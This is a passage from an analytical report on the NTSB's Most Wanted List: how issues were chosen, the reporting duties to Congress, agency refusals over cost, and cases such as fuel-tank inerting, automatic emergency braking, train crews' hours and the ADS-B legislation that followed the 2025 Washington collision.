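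Cost-benefit analysis is also difficult for measures whose benefits are indirect. A cockpit image recorder may help investigators of one crash prevent a later one, but nobody knows in advance how many lives that will save. The NTSB reported in 2021 that the FAA had cited the difficulty of analysing costs and benefits as one obstacle to requiring these recorders, along with retrofitting problems, privacy and security. Michael Huerta, a former head of the FAA, told The Air Current that such analysis is easier "when you're looking backwards or you have actual data".

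The NTSB's position is a much better defence of how it writes recommendations than of how it chose ten issues for special attention. If investigators had to show that every recommendation would pay for itself, they might never make the ones that depend on new technology, and the recipient has to do the analysis anyway. But choosing ten issues means comparing what different campaigns might achieve, and a campaign for a rule that will fail the regulator's cost test may well be wasted unless it can persuade Congress to order the rule instead.

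### What GAO asked for and what changed

GAO compared the design of the NTSB's process with seven steps it considers essential for planning a systematic decision, and found that the NTSB had met them all. GAO did not object to the NTSB's use of judgement or ask it to follow the scores. But auditors could not tell from the documents alone why the offices had proposed the 15 issues or why staff had sent those particular eight to the Board, so they had to ask the people involved.

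GAO therefore recommended that the NTSB keep fuller records of its staff's evaluations and explain publicly why it believed each issue was "ripe for action". GAO was concerned that people who could not see why the Board had chosen the issues might doubt their merit and pay them less attention. Robert Sumwalt accepted both recommendations. Transport Topics' *GAO’s Recommendations on NTSB’s ‘Most Wanted List’ Prompt Action* quotes a letter in which he called transparency one of the agency's "core values".

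For the 2021 list the NTSB replaced its six criteria with four:

| Criterion | What staff had to show |
|---|---|
| Level of validation | At least one open recommendation, with support from NTSB findings or outside evidence |
| Level of action | Recipients had done too little, had responded badly or had left the problem for a long time |
| Level of risk and consequence | The problem was large, likely to recur or severe |
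| Potential benefit from NTSB advocacy | Action was urgent, or the NTSB's attention could get the recommendations adopted |

The old criteria favoured issues with a good chance of having their recommendations closed within two years, whereas the new ones favoured issues with a record of poor responses. This moved the list towards harder cases, although staff could still argue under the last criterion that the NTSB's help would make a difference.

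Staff presented their proposals against these criteria at the public meeting in April 2021, and some of their arguments explained why 2021 was a good time to act. Highway staff noted that the federal road safety regulator was about to revise its programme for rating new cars, which gave the NTSB an opportunity to press for collision-avoidance technology. Other arguments were much weaker. The main reason staff gave for including safety management systems in aviation was that the NTSB's "unique voice" had a high potential to get the recommendations adopted, which repeats the criterion. For pipelines, staff cited minimal progress in 50 years, which shows how badly the improvement was needed but hardly suggests that two more years of advocacy would succeed.

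The NTSB also posted its method and a recording of the meeting on its website. In April 2022, the Board changed its internal order to require staff to give members a written justification for every proposed issue, along with the scoring worksheets. GAO marked both of its recommendations as implemented. The NTSB retired the list before the Board had used the new order to choose issues for it.

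## Publicity aimed at federal agencies and companies

Once the Board approved a list, it spent the next year or two trying to get particular organisations to act on it. Some recommendations needed a federal regulator to write a rule, and others needed companies to change their equipment or training. The NTSB relied on publicity and, for about twenty years, on a law that made the Department of Transportation (DOT) report to Congress on listed recommendations. The agencies said the list made no difference to them, but the FAA adopted some listed recommendations after years of resistance, and carmakers fitted automatic brakes before any rule required them.

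### Launches, campaigns and ratings

The NTSB launched each new list at a press event. At the February 2019 launch, Sumwalt said the NTSB was "counting on industry, advocates and government to act", Mass Transit reported. Staff wrote a plan of messages and tactics for each issue, and each Board member generally took charge of two of the ten issues, giving interviews and speeches about them. Three of the NTSB's five technical offices told GAO that this support from the Board was a key benefit of getting an issue listed. A regulator presumably finds it harder to ignore a presidential appointee who keeps raising an issue in public than a letter from investigators, which it can leave to junior staff.

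The Board also reviewed progress in public. After the November 2004 review, its announcement listed the issues by agency, with a rating and a press contact for each. The Board lowered its rating of the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates truck and bus companies, from timely to slow progress because the agency had done too little to write a rule on unsafe operators. It called the FAA's response on aircraft icing unacceptable, noting that the oldest icing recommendations on the list were eight years old. It closed a request to the truck and bus regulator about protecting bus passengers because it decided the job belonged mainly to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for new vehicles.

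Such reviews continued after the list changed format. *NTSB: Slow Progress on 'Most Wanted' Items* (Werfelman, 2022) reports that in April 2022 the NTSB was unhappy with the responses to seven of the 19 aviation recommendations on the list.

NTSB officials told GAO that they considered a campaign successful if it raised public awareness or led to any step towards carrying out a recommendation. Almost any campaign could meet that standard, so the NTSB's own view of its success is weak evidence that the publicity led anyone to act.

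### The yearly report to Congress

In December 2003 Congress gave the list a role in law by requiring the Secretary of Transportation to report every February 1 on the "regulatory status" of each recommendation to the department that was on the NTSB's "most wanted list". The department had to keep reporting on a recommendation until it took final regulatory action or stated that it should take none. Until the law changed, the Secretary had sent Congress a report each January containing the previous year's recommendations and the department's replies.

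Congress originally meant the duty to expire after the February 2008 report, but made it permanent in 2006. The U.S. Code's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations* (2019) required the NTSB to notify one House committee and one Senate committee if it had not received the report by March 1. Once the Secretary had submitted the report, the NTSB had 90 days to send its comments to the department and both committees. This gave Congress both the department's and the NTSB's accounts of the same recommendation. But the department could satisfy the law by stating every year that it was still working on a rule, or by refusing a recommendation once, after which it could stop reporting on it.

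The 2018 law that made the NTSB publish its method for choosing issues left this duty unchanged and added another. The U.S. Code's *Reports, studies, and retrospective reviews* requires the agency to review all its open recommendations at least every five years and decide whether to update, close or reissue each one.

The duty did not cover the Coast Guard, which sets many marine safety standards, because the agency had moved from DOT to the new Department of Homeland Security earlier in 2003. The NTSB later asked Congress to require a yearly report from the Coast Guard Commandant too, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Asks for Funding & Personnel Increases, Expanded & Clarified Authorities*.

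The NTSB further weakened the reporting duty when it redesigned the list in 2011. The law covered the recommendations on the list, but the list now consisted of broad issues. DOT's *Status of Actions Addressing NTSB Safety Issue Areas* (2017) therefore paraphrased each issue's heading and gave the department's agencies' descriptions of their recent work on it. The January 2022 report on the last list also highlighted recent actions, according to DOT. An agency can nearly always find some recent activity on a subject as broad as fatigue, so Congress would have learned much less from reports like these than from a plain account of which recommendations the department had adopted.

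After the NTSB retired the list at the end of 2023, the department still had to report on old entries that it had neither adopted nor refused. According to the U.S. Code, Congress removed that duty on May 16, 2024. The same law repealed the 2018 requirement that the NTSB publish its selection method, according to a summary by House Transportation Committee Democrats.

Congress also now requires the NTSB to list each year the recommendations to DOT or the Coast Guard that it closed as unacceptable in the previous 12 months. Under the current text, which PolicyRisk's *Reports, Studies, and Retrospective Reviews* reproduces, the list must include any explanation the agency gave and any reason the NTSB had for rejecting it, including why an alternative remedy fell short. This adds the Coast Guard to the reporting, but covers only recommendations that the NTSB has stopped pursuing. DOT must still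 report separately each year on open airline recommendations. A 2002 law also requires a yearly report to Congress on pipeline recommendations, but only on those the NTSB made in the previous year.

### What 20 organisations told GAO

For its 2020 audit, GAO asked 20 organisations how they used the list. Ten had each received at least two recommendations on the list: five federal transport agencies, three state organisations and two industry groups. The other ten were advocacy groups and industry associations that had worked with the NTSB. GAO chose the 20 to cover every type of transport and warned that their views might not be typical.

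Officials at 14 of the 20 organisations said they could use listed recommendations as evidence for their own efforts, such as promoting a programme, lobbying or starting work on a rule. When one advocacy group was trying to get a state to require ignition locks, which stop a drunk driver from starting a car, it told the legislature that the device was on the NTSB's list. Another group used the list to find or check possible solutions because it could not afford its own investigations. A third disagreed with the NTSB about lowering the drink-driving limit, but said that measures were generally easier to get adopted when the NTSB put its resources behind them.

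The five federal agencies also told GAO that an NTSB recommendation could strengthen the case for a rule when data already justified starting work on it.

But none of the ten recipients said the list had influenced its actions or made it more inclined to do what the NTSB wanted. They already corresponded with the NTSB about every open recommendation, listed or not, and one said that listing its recommendations did not make them more urgent. In 2010 the Federal Railroad Administration had told News21, "We do not consider the NTSB's 'Most Wanted' list when assessing our response". It added that it treated all NTSB recommendations alike and had its own programme for identifying important safety issues.

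These answers are good evidence that officials did not consult the list when they decided what to do, but weaker evidence that the list had no effect. An agency has little reason to tell an auditor that bad publicity changed its mind, and the list may have influenced it indirectly. If an advocacy group used the list to persuade legislators to pass a law, the agency could truthfully say that it acted because of the law. GAO's sample also included no airline or carmaker, so it provides very little evidence about companies.

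### Why agencies refused

Eight of the ten recipients told GAO that the recommendations themselves could limit the list's usefulness. Recipients complained that the NTSB ignored cost, political sensitivities and technical feasibility.

The NTSB recommended breathalysers on all trains, but the Federal Railroad Administration decided against a rule because of a cost-benefit calculation that more publicity would not have changed. The devices would have cost $80 million to install and $20 million a year to maintain, or about $280 million over ten years. In the late 2010s, DOT valued each life saved at roughly $10 million, so the devices would have had to prevent about 28 deaths over those ten years to justify their cost, leaving aside injuries and damage.

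In 2011 the NTSB asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration to prohibit truck and bus drivers from using any mobile phone, including hands-free ones, except in an emergency. The agency joined the regulator for pipelines and hazardous materials in prohibiting hand-held phones, but told the NTSB that it did not have enough research or crash data to justify prohibiting hands-free phones as well. The NTSB closed the recommendation as unacceptable, which gave the agency no credit for the part it had adopted. Agency officials also complained that the NTSB's wording was often so prescriptive that they could comply only by writing a new rule, which is a politically sensitive process.

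The NTSB replies that technology and politics keep changing. That is a fair reason to recommend a measure that a regulator cannot yet justify. It is much less clear why a publicity campaign would help in the meantime, unless it also brings new evidence or persuades Congress to order the measure.

### Three aviation cases

The NTSB and the FAA also often disagreed about cost. For the television news unit InvestigateTV, Featherston, Sterman and colleagues analysed the NTSB's aviation recommendations since 2000 in *Up in the Air* (2025). The NTSB had sent 1,396 of its 1,752 recommendations to the FAA. It had closed nearly a quarter of these because it found the FAA's response unacceptable or had replaced them with newer ones. Another 187 were still open, 15 of them after more than ten years, and the NTSB considered the FAA's response to about a third of the open ones unacceptable. The journalists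 read the two agencies' correspondence about the responses judged unacceptable and found references to cost-benefit analysis in at least 29 cases and the word "cost" in 90.

The figure of nearly a quarter may overstate how often the FAA refused, because the FAA could have adopted some of the newer recommendations later. The analysis also covers all aviation recommendations, not just listed ones, so it does not directly measure the effect of the list. But about a third of the open recommendations had unacceptable responses, which is close to the seven out of 19 in the NTSB's 2022 review of listed recommendations. Listing did not obviously get the NTSB better responses, although the Board tended to list the harder cases.

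**Fuel-tank inerting.** The Board put explosive fuel-tank vapour on the list in 1997, the year after the explosion on TWA Flight 800 killed 230 people. It wanted quick changes to make the vapour less flammable and, later, new designs to keep it from forming an explosive mixture. One such design is inerting, which feeds nitrogen into the tank until there is too little oxygen for the vapour to burn.

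The FAA at first concentrated on removing whatever could ignite the vapour, such as damaged wiring, while industry advisers argued that inerting systems were too heavy and expensive. Then FAA engineers developed a simpler, lighter system, and in February 2004 the agency announced that it would propose a rule. At the November 2004 review, the NTSB rated the FAA's long-term response acceptable but its response on the quick changes unacceptable, because it had done too little. The FAA issued the final rule in 2008, 11 years after the listing.

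The cheaper system was probably the main reason the FAA changed its position. It may also have helped that Marion Blakey, the former NTSB Chairman who had complained about the static list, was running the FAA by then. The NTSB counted the rule among the list's achievements when it retired the list. Eleven years of publicity may well have given the FAA a reason to keep looking for a workable system, though the list can hardly be credited with the engineering.

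**Child restraints.** US airlines let a child under two fly on a parent's lap. The NTSB wanted every child to have a restraint, and Paula Sind-Prunier, its chief of safety recommendations, called the idea a "no-brainer" in an interview with News21. The FAA promised a rule only seven months after the NTSB put the recommendation on the list, one of the quickest apparent responses to any listing, but abandoned the plan in 2005.

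The FAA's reason was that a child in a restraint needs a seat, which usually means another ticket. Some families would drive to avoid the extra fare, and driving is far more dangerous than flying, so a rule meant to protect babies could increase deaths. The NTSB was not persuaded, but it gave up the following year.

The disagreement depended largely on how many families would switch to driving. Very few babies die in airline crashes that they could have survived in a restraint, so even a small increase in driving could cancel out the benefit. The NTSB's accounts of babies thrown around cabins could not settle the disagreement, though better evidence about how families respond to higher fares might have.

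Charter operators fly under less strict rules than airlines. After a chartered jet crash killed nine people in Akron, Ohio, in 2015, the NTSB asked the FAA to require these operators to have a safety management system, as large airlines already had to. It also asked the FAA, in recommendation A-16-34, to require equipment to record flight data and a programme to analyse it, so that an operator could notice dangerous flying before it led to a crash. Both subjects were on the NTSB's last Most Wanted List.

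In 2024 the FAA issued a rule requiring safety management systems, a step the NTSB had recommended and then reiterated seven times. Recommendation A-16-34, on flight-data monitoring, was still open in 2025 after five reiterations. Featherston and colleagues counted at least 19 deaths in the accidents that led the NTSB to repeat it. Those accidents include the 2020 helicopter crash that killed the basketball player Kobe Bryant and eight others. Flight-data monitoring would not necessarily have prevented all of them.

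The two recommendations had the same origin and went to the same agency, and the NTSB publicised both, so publicity cannot explain why only one succeeded. The FAA could extend its existing safety management rule for airlines. In 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Congress had also ordered the agency to write one for aircraft manufacturers, and the FAA added charter operators to the same project. A small company can fit a safety management system to its size, but flight-data monitoring is harder to scale down because an operator with three aircraft still needs recorders in all of them and someone to study the results.

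The FAA had treated charter operators more leniently before. In 2006 a Comair jet tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 people. The FAA carried out most of the 11 recommendations the NTSB sent it. The NTSB closed two others and rated the FAA's response to them unacceptable, because the FAA had applied them to airlines but not to other flights for hire. One of the two was for equipment to warn pilots that they had lined up on the wrong runway.

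### Automatic emergency braking

No law requires companies to respond to the NTSB, and they did not have to report to Congress about the list. But a company can act much sooner than a regulator because it can change its products without writing a rule and defending it in court.

Automatic emergency braking warns a driver of an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver does not react. The NTSB included collision avoidance on its 2013 list. In 2015 it recommended that vehicle makers fit collision warnings as standard equipment, and add automatic braking once NHTSA set a standard for it. The Board included collision avoidance again on its 2016 list and every later one. In March 2016, two months after that year's list was launched, 20 carmakers that sold nearly all new cars in the United States promised to make automatic braking standard on almost all of them by September 2022.

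The timing makes the list look more effective than it probably was. Ten of the carmakers had agreed to the idea in September 2015, before the 2016 list came out. NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, had arranged the pledge. The institute also rated cars on crash prevention, which gave carmakers a commercial reason to fit the brakes, and they preferred a voluntary promise to a federal rule. The NTSB's recommendations and earlier publicity may have added to the pressure, but their effect is hard to separate from these other influences.

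The pledge did get the technology into cars. About 90 percent of new cars now have some form of automatic braking, according to an NHTSA figure in Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). But a carmaker could meet the pledge with a system that merely slowed the car in tests at 25 miles per hour or less, and the system did not have to detect pedestrians.

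Congress ordered a binding standard in its 2021 infrastructure law, and NHTSA issued one in April 2024. From September 2029, new cars would have to brake for pedestrians and avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour. At higher speeds, up to 90, they would have to brake automatically but not necessarily avoid a collision.

Carmakers had volunteered to install a basic version of automatic emergency braking, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, sued to overturn the federal rule requiring a more advanced one. The group's *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation's Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) announced the lawsuit while praising the technology as "game-changing". The group considered the rule "practically impossible with available technology", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration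 Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2025). NHTSA had already rejected the group's request to reconsider the rule, but a week after the lawsuit, under a new administration, it announced that it was reconsidering.

The case is on hold while NHTSA revises the rule. On November 24, 2026, the agency proposed to give major carmakers until September 2031 and small manufacturers until September 2032. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (2026) cites preliminary tests in which 2025 model-year cars could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. The agency is also asking for evidence on whether the standard is practical and whether unexpected braking creates risks, so it may change the requirements as well as the deadline.

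NHTSA has not yet extended the 2029 deadline, despite the title of the announcement. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal is formally published. The deadline stands unless the agency adopts the change, as the law firm Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explained before the proposal came out. The department has two other automatic braking projects on its 2026 agenda, one of which NHTSA shares with the truck and bus regulator, according to Sidley, another law firm.

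Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary because the original rule gave carmakers more than five years to comply. The group also found the decision puzzling because the same department is speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which depend on automatic braking. NHTSA's test results suggest that current systems fall short of the standard. But carmakers had almost three years left to improve them when the agency proposed the extension, and a later deadline gives them less reason to hurry.

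In its last Most Wanted List, the NTSB asked the government to require collision-avoidance technology on all vehicles. As of December 2026, almost every new car has automatic emergency braking because carmakers agreed to install it, and no new car has to meet the federal standard for it yet.

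## Testimony to Congress and laws that order adoption

When a regulator refuses a recommendation, the NTSB can ask Congress to order its adoption. Board members testify regularly to the committees that write transport laws, and a member of Congress can put a recommendation into a bill almost unchanged because the investigators have already described the danger, chosen a remedy and named the agency that should act. Congress passed a major rail safety law this way in 2008, after the law's main provisions had been on the list for years. In December 2026, Congress was close to passing an aviation law prompted by a collision near Washington in January 2025, 13 months after the list ended.

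### From a hearing to an order

In early 2023 Jennifer Homendy testified to the House committee that was preparing a new law on the FAA. The NTSB had more than 300 open aviation recommendations, and she could discuss only a few. Her prepared statement, the NTSB's *On FAA Reauthorization*, cited the list on two subjects, flight recorders and companies that sell balloon rides, parachute jumps and similar trips under the lighter rules for private flying. She also covered subjects not on the list, such as turbulence, tired cargo pilots and aircraft landing on the wrong runway. The list let her mark a request as a priority, but the Board was willing to take any open recommendation to Congress.

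She also asked for 25-hour cockpit voice recorders. The NTSB had recommended them in 2018, and crews were still recording over evidence that investigators needed, most recently after a runway incident at New York's Kennedy airport. Congress included 25-hour recorders in the aviation law it passed in May 2024. The Kennedy incident was recent when the committee began its work, so it may have influenced Congress as much as the testimony did.

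Many recommendations don't need action by Congress. After the Mutiny Bay seaplane crash, the NTSB urgently recommended a check of the lock ring on every aircraft of that type, and the FAA ordered one within a week. The check cost operators little. Going to Congress makes more sense when a recommendation is expensive or the regulator has no power to carry it out.

### What an order changes

Agencies have often refused NTSB recommendations because they could not show that a rule's benefits would justify its costs. If Congress orders the rule, the agency usually still estimates costs and benefits, but it can use the results only to decide how to comply, not whether to. Congress has already decided that the improvement is worth the money, and it doesn't have to publish a calculation to support that decision.

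A law that orders adoption also protects the agency politically. Officials can point to the law when they impose an expensive rule, instead of having to defend the rule to the industry and the White House as their own choice. Congress can also set a deadline and call in the head of the agency if the agency misses it.

Even when a law orders adoption, the agency writes the details and can be slow to do so, as NHTSA has been with automatic emergency braking. Congress does not always assume that agencies have complied. In August 2008 the DOT Office of Inspector General (2008) reported on the Federal Railroad Administration's progress in carrying out NTSB recommendations and 50 rail safety mandates that Congress had passed since 1990.

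One objection to mandates is that they bypass cost-benefit analysis, which exists partly to stop governments from spending heavily to prevent a rare kind of accident because the last one was horrifying. Congress is more likely than a regulator to spend this way.

### Train crews' hours

The NTSB repeatedly recommended that the Federal Railroad Administration write scientifically based limits on train crews' hours within two years. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Railroad Safety Programs*, a September 2008 briefing for Congress, says the Department of Transportation, which includes the railroad agency, could not act on such recommendations because the limits were in the statute. Congress first set those limits in 1907 and had last changed them substantially in 1969, while regulators set the hours of pilots, truck drivers and ships' crews.

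The regulator agreed that there was a problem, testifying that the limits "do not seem adequate to effectively control fatigue." More publicity aimed at the agency would not have helped, because only Congress could change the limits.

The old law let crews work for up to 12 hours at a stretch. They had to have ten hours off after a full 12 hours, but only eight after a shorter shift. Someone working just under 12 hours could therefore start a new shift every 20 hours and work 36 shifts, or about 432 hours, in a 30-day month, compared with a limit of 100 hours for an airline pilot.

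James Oberstar, the Democrat who chaired the House transport committee, used this comparison in the debate on the bill, recorded in the Congressional Record as *Federal Railroad Safety Improvement Act of 2007* (2007). He also quoted NTSB testimony that many railroads required "the most burdensome, fatigue-inducing work schedule" in federally regulated transport.

The comparison was somewhat misleading, because hardly anyone worked 432 hours. The Congressional Research Service cites industry data from 1998 and 1999 showing that crews averaged 125 to 175 hours a month, and fewer than 1 percent worked more than 300. A better argument was that crews' rest was short and unpredictable. A railroad could call a worker two hours before a shift, so eight hours off might include only five or six hours of undisturbed rest. Freight crews often finished a shift without knowing when the next one would start.

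Crews also spent many hours in what the industry calls limbo time. When a crew reached the 12-hour limit away from a terminal, it had to stop the train and wait for a ride. The law counted this time as neither work nor rest, and the crew had to stay awake and alert. In June 2004 a Union Pacific train hit another train at Macdona, Texas, and released chlorine gas that killed three people. Its engineer had worked a 22-hour day, including ten hours of limbo time, according to a September 2007 U.S. House committee report.

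The same report attributes nearly 40 percent of train accidents to human factors, with fatigue playing a part in about a quarter of those. By these figures, fatigue is a factor in roughly one train accident in ten, which is enough to justify action, though many of these accidents would have had other causes too.

The NTSB had included human fatigue on its list since 1990, and it listed limits on train crews' hours in 1999 and again in 2006. The Rail Safety Improvement Act of 2008 changed those limits by requiring railroads to give workers at least ten consecutive hours off in every 24 (NTSB, 2008), and it also restricted limbo time. Under the final text, the regulator itself could lengthen the minimum rest period, so a future NTSB recommendation on that subject would go to an agency that could adopt it.

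Congress did not abolish limbo time. The House had agreed to reduce it over three years to ten hours a month. Bill Shuster, a Republican who helped negotiate the bill, said a complete ban could have forced some workers to move closer to new reporting points. An investigator could reasonably recommend a ban, but legislators had to consider how it would affect the workers they were trying to protect.

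Elaine Weinstein, who had run the NTSB's advocacy division, told News21 that without an order from Congress many recommendations "would not have been closed in an acceptable status". Her view is more believable because she might have been expected to credit her division's campaigns instead. She was certainly right about crew hours. Her view also implies that listing a recommendation often failed to persuade the agency that received it. If so, much of any effect the list had must have come through Congress.

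### The Chatsworth collision and the vote

On September 12, 2008, a Metrolink commuter train and a Union Pacific freight train collided head-on in the Chatsworth area of Los Angeles. The crash killed 25 people and injured 135. President Bush signed the rail safety law 34 days later, but the order of events suggests that the crash alone did not produce it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 17, 2007 | The House passes its bill by 377 to 38 |
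| August 1, 2008 | The Senate passes its own version by unanimous consent |
| September 12, 2008 | The Chatsworth collision |
| September 24, 2008 | The House approves a final text, combined with a bill to fund Amtrak |
| October 1, 2008 | The Senate agrees by 74 to 24 |
| October 16, 2008 | The President signs the law |

Both chambers had passed bills dealing with crew hours and automatic train control before the Chatsworth crash. The House vote, recorded in Voteview's *110th Congress > House > Vote 973*, came 11 months before it. No recent disaster on that scale had prompted the vote. Shuster told the House that 2006 had been the safest year in the history of American railroads, with 16 employees and two passengers killed. But the committee report described several earlier accidents, including a 2005 collision at Graniteville, South Carolina, where chlorine gas killed nine people and forced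 about 5,400 from their homes.

A change in control of the House probably mattered more. Oberstar said he had introduced a broad rail safety bill in each of the previous five Congresses, starting in the late 1990s. He had promised to move one as soon as his party won a majority and he could lead the committee. The Democrats took control in January 2007, and the House passed his bill that October. Because the NTSB had relisted crew hours in 2006, those two dates alone could make the list appear to have worked quickly.

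The crash very likely sped up the bill's last stage. The House and Senate had not settled their differences in the six weeks before the crash, although Congress was in recess for most of August. The House approved a final text 12 days after the crash. Without it, the bill might still have passed that autumn, or it might have lapsed when that Congress ended.

The 24 votes against the final bill, all from Republicans, are a poor measure of opposition to rail safety. The Amtrak funding was the more contentious part of the package, according to BLET, the locomotive engineers' union. No senator had objected to the safety bill on its own in August.

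The bill's sponsors mentioned the list when they introduced the bill, in a summary that BLET published. The committee report and Oberstar, speaking on the House floor, also cited it. All three references were to automatic train control. To argue for shorter hours, Oberstar and the committee relied on the NTSB's testimony and accident findings, which would have existed without the list.

### Positive train control

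Positive train control had been on the list since 1990. The House's 2007 bill would have required it by the end of 2014, with a possible two-year extension, but only on the largest railroads. Congress toughened the bill after the Chatsworth crash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *President signs rail safety act*. The final deadline was a year later than the House's, but the law also covered passenger railroads such as Metrolink.

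Shuster put the cost at about $3 billion. The Federal Railroad Administration later estimated that its rule would cost roughly 20 times its benefits, but issued it anyway because the law required it. A recommendation alone could not have led the agency to adopt a rule with costs so far above its benefits.

The estimate also gave good reason for caution. Most of the nearly 1,000 people who died on American railroads each year were trespassers or motorists at crossings, whom the system does little to protect, and spending the same money on protecting them might have saved more lives. The strongest counterargument is that a collision near a town can release a cloud of chlorine, as happened at Graniteville, and estimates based on past deaths may understate the danger of a much worse accident.

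GAO noted that Congress later moved the deadline to 2018 and allowed extensions to the end of 2020 for railroads that met certain conditions. The railroads finished in 2020, 12 years after the law passed. The law itself had come 18 years after the first list.

### A campaign without a list

On January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet arriving from Wichita collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard died in the worst American air disaster since 2001. A year later, the NTSB concluded that the FAA had let helicopters fly close to the airport with nothing to separate them from airliners. Shepardson reported that the FAA had also failed to act on earlier recommendations to move the helicopters. The NTSB made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA.

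The main dispute was over a system called ADS-B. An aircraft with ADS-B Out broadcasts its position, and one with ADS-B In receives those broadcasts and shows the pilots what is flying nearby. Aircraft in busy airspace already had to carry ADS-B Out, but ADS-B In was optional. The NTSB wanted both to be compulsory, as it had recommended before the collision. Homendy said ADS-B In could have alerted the airliner's pilots 59 seconds before impact and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before.

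The Army had left the helicopter's ADS-B Out transmitter off for security reasons, even though the flight was only for training, and investigators found that the equipment would not have worked anyway, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). ADS-B In can still show an aircraft that is not broadcasting, because ground stations can relay radar positions to cockpit displays. But the case for requiring ADS-B In is weaker if military aircraft can routinely leave their transmitters off, so Congress had to deal with both the lack of an ADS-B In requirement and the military's use of ADS-B Out.

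The FAA acted on some of the recommendations that cost less to carry out. By September 2026 it had told controllers to keep helicopters and airliners apart, finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities and begun reviews in six others. It had not told the NTSB whether it would write a rule on ADS-B In. The NTSB judged 11 of the FAA's 33 replies unacceptable, including the one about ADS-B In.

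Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told Reuters in July that his agency could move forward on ADS-B without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. The railroad regulator had lacked the power to change crews' hours without Congress, but the FAA apparently wanted an order even though it could act alone. With an order, it would not have to justify the expense to airlines and private pilots on its own authority.

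In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In. House leaders brought the bill up under a fast-track procedure that needs a two-thirds majority, and it fell one vote short. In April 2026 the House voted 396 to 10 for its own bill, the ALERT Act, which was meant to address all 50 NTSB recommendations.

Both chambers had voted overwhelmingly for aviation safety bills, but they took eight more months to agree on a text. The hardest question was when military aircraft could fly without broadcasting their location. On November 17 Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced a deal that covered only civilian aircraft, according to EconoTimes' *Senators Agree on Civilian Aircraft Locator Rule for Pending Bill* (2026).

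The committees announced a full agreement on December 7. Every aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out would also need ADS-B In by the end of 2031 (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). Larger aircraft would need built-in systems with visual and audible alerts. Some others could use portable devices, which many private pilots already connect to a tablet. The FAA would have to review helicopter routes across the country.

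The agreement would also narrow the military's exemption. The Defense Department could no longer use it for routine flights, for flights that keep pilots in practice or for carrying other federal officials. Government auditors would compare how often agencies used the exemption before and after the change, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026).

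As of December 7, 2026, the ADS-B legislation was still a bill. Congressional leaders expected to attach it to a large year-end package, possibly a government funding bill due for a vote that week, which the President would then have to sign. *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* (Daleo, 2026) reported that 47 of the NTSB's 50 recommendations were still open. If the bill passes, airlines will have five years to fit the equipment, and Congress may extend that deadline, as it did for positive train control.

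### Crashes, families, testimony and the list

In both campaigns, a crash affected when Congress acted. The Chatsworth crash sped up a bill that both chambers had already passed. The Washington collision killed more than twice as many people, but the campaign it started took more than 22 months to produce an agreed text. Congress's earlier work also helps explain the difference. Before the 2008 crash, it had already held the hearings and done most of the bargaining, while in 2025 it still had to work out how to treat the military.

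The NTSB's investigations and testimony gave Congress specific measures to order. The Senate was able to pass the ROTOR Act a month before the NTSB announced its findings on the Washington collision partly because the NTSB had been recommending ADS-B In for years. A crash creates demand for action, but legislators who respond within weeks or months need a remedy that somebody has already worked out. An open recommendation can provide one whether or not it has ever been on the Most Wanted List.

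Bereaved families had a much clearer role after the Washington collision than after Chatsworth. The rail law was signed only 34 days after Chatsworth, which left little time for a campaign. After the Washington collision, relatives travelled to the Capitol repeatedly. Homendy joined some of them in September 2026 to press for legislation, and the senators announced their November deal at an event that a families' group had organised. That day, relatives stood in the shape of an aeroplane around 67 empty chairs outside the Capitol.

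Cantwell and Representative Rick Larsen both thanked the families when the final deal came, but this is weak evidence of influence, since politicians would thank grieving relatives in any case. The length of the campaign is better evidence. News coverage of a crash usually fades within weeks, but the families gave members of Congress a reason to keep negotiating after the one-vote defeat and through months of argument over military flights. The NTSB had hoped that its list would keep up this kind of pressure, but the families could also go to senators' offices and ask why nothing had happened.

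The Washington campaign shows that the NTSB can bring a recommendation close to becoming law without a list. It does not show that the list was useless, because the collision was unusually easy to publicise. It was the worst American air disaster in more than two decades, and it happened a few miles from the Capitol, at an airport that members of Congress use regularly.

The list should have been most useful for dangers like crew fatigue, which kill a few people at a time and leave no large group of families to campaign. The House voted to change crews' hours without a recent major disaster, which is the best evidence in either campaign that steady advocacy can work. But fatigue had been on the list for nearly 17 years by then, and the vote came only after control of the House changed. The list may have helped keep attention on fatigue until Oberstar could act, but his own bills and the NTSB's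 testimony would probably have done that anyway.

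## Lobbying the states

Congress cannot order a state legislature to pass a law, as it can order the FAA to write a rule. The states set the rules on seat belts, child seats, drink-driving limits and motorcycle helmets, and they write much of the law on recreational boating. Since most transport deaths happen on the roads, the NTSB had to persuade the states one at a time. Nearly all of them passed laws on booster seats, but only one lowered its drink-driving limit to the level the NTSB wanted, and several weakened their motorcycle helmet laws.

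State laws were on the list from the start. The 1990 headings in the NTSB archive include drunk boating, compulsory seat belts and administrative licence revocation, which lets a state suspend a drunk driver's licence without waiting for a conviction. In 2010, five of the 21 headings depended mainly on state law.

### Letters, testimony and the law on lobbying

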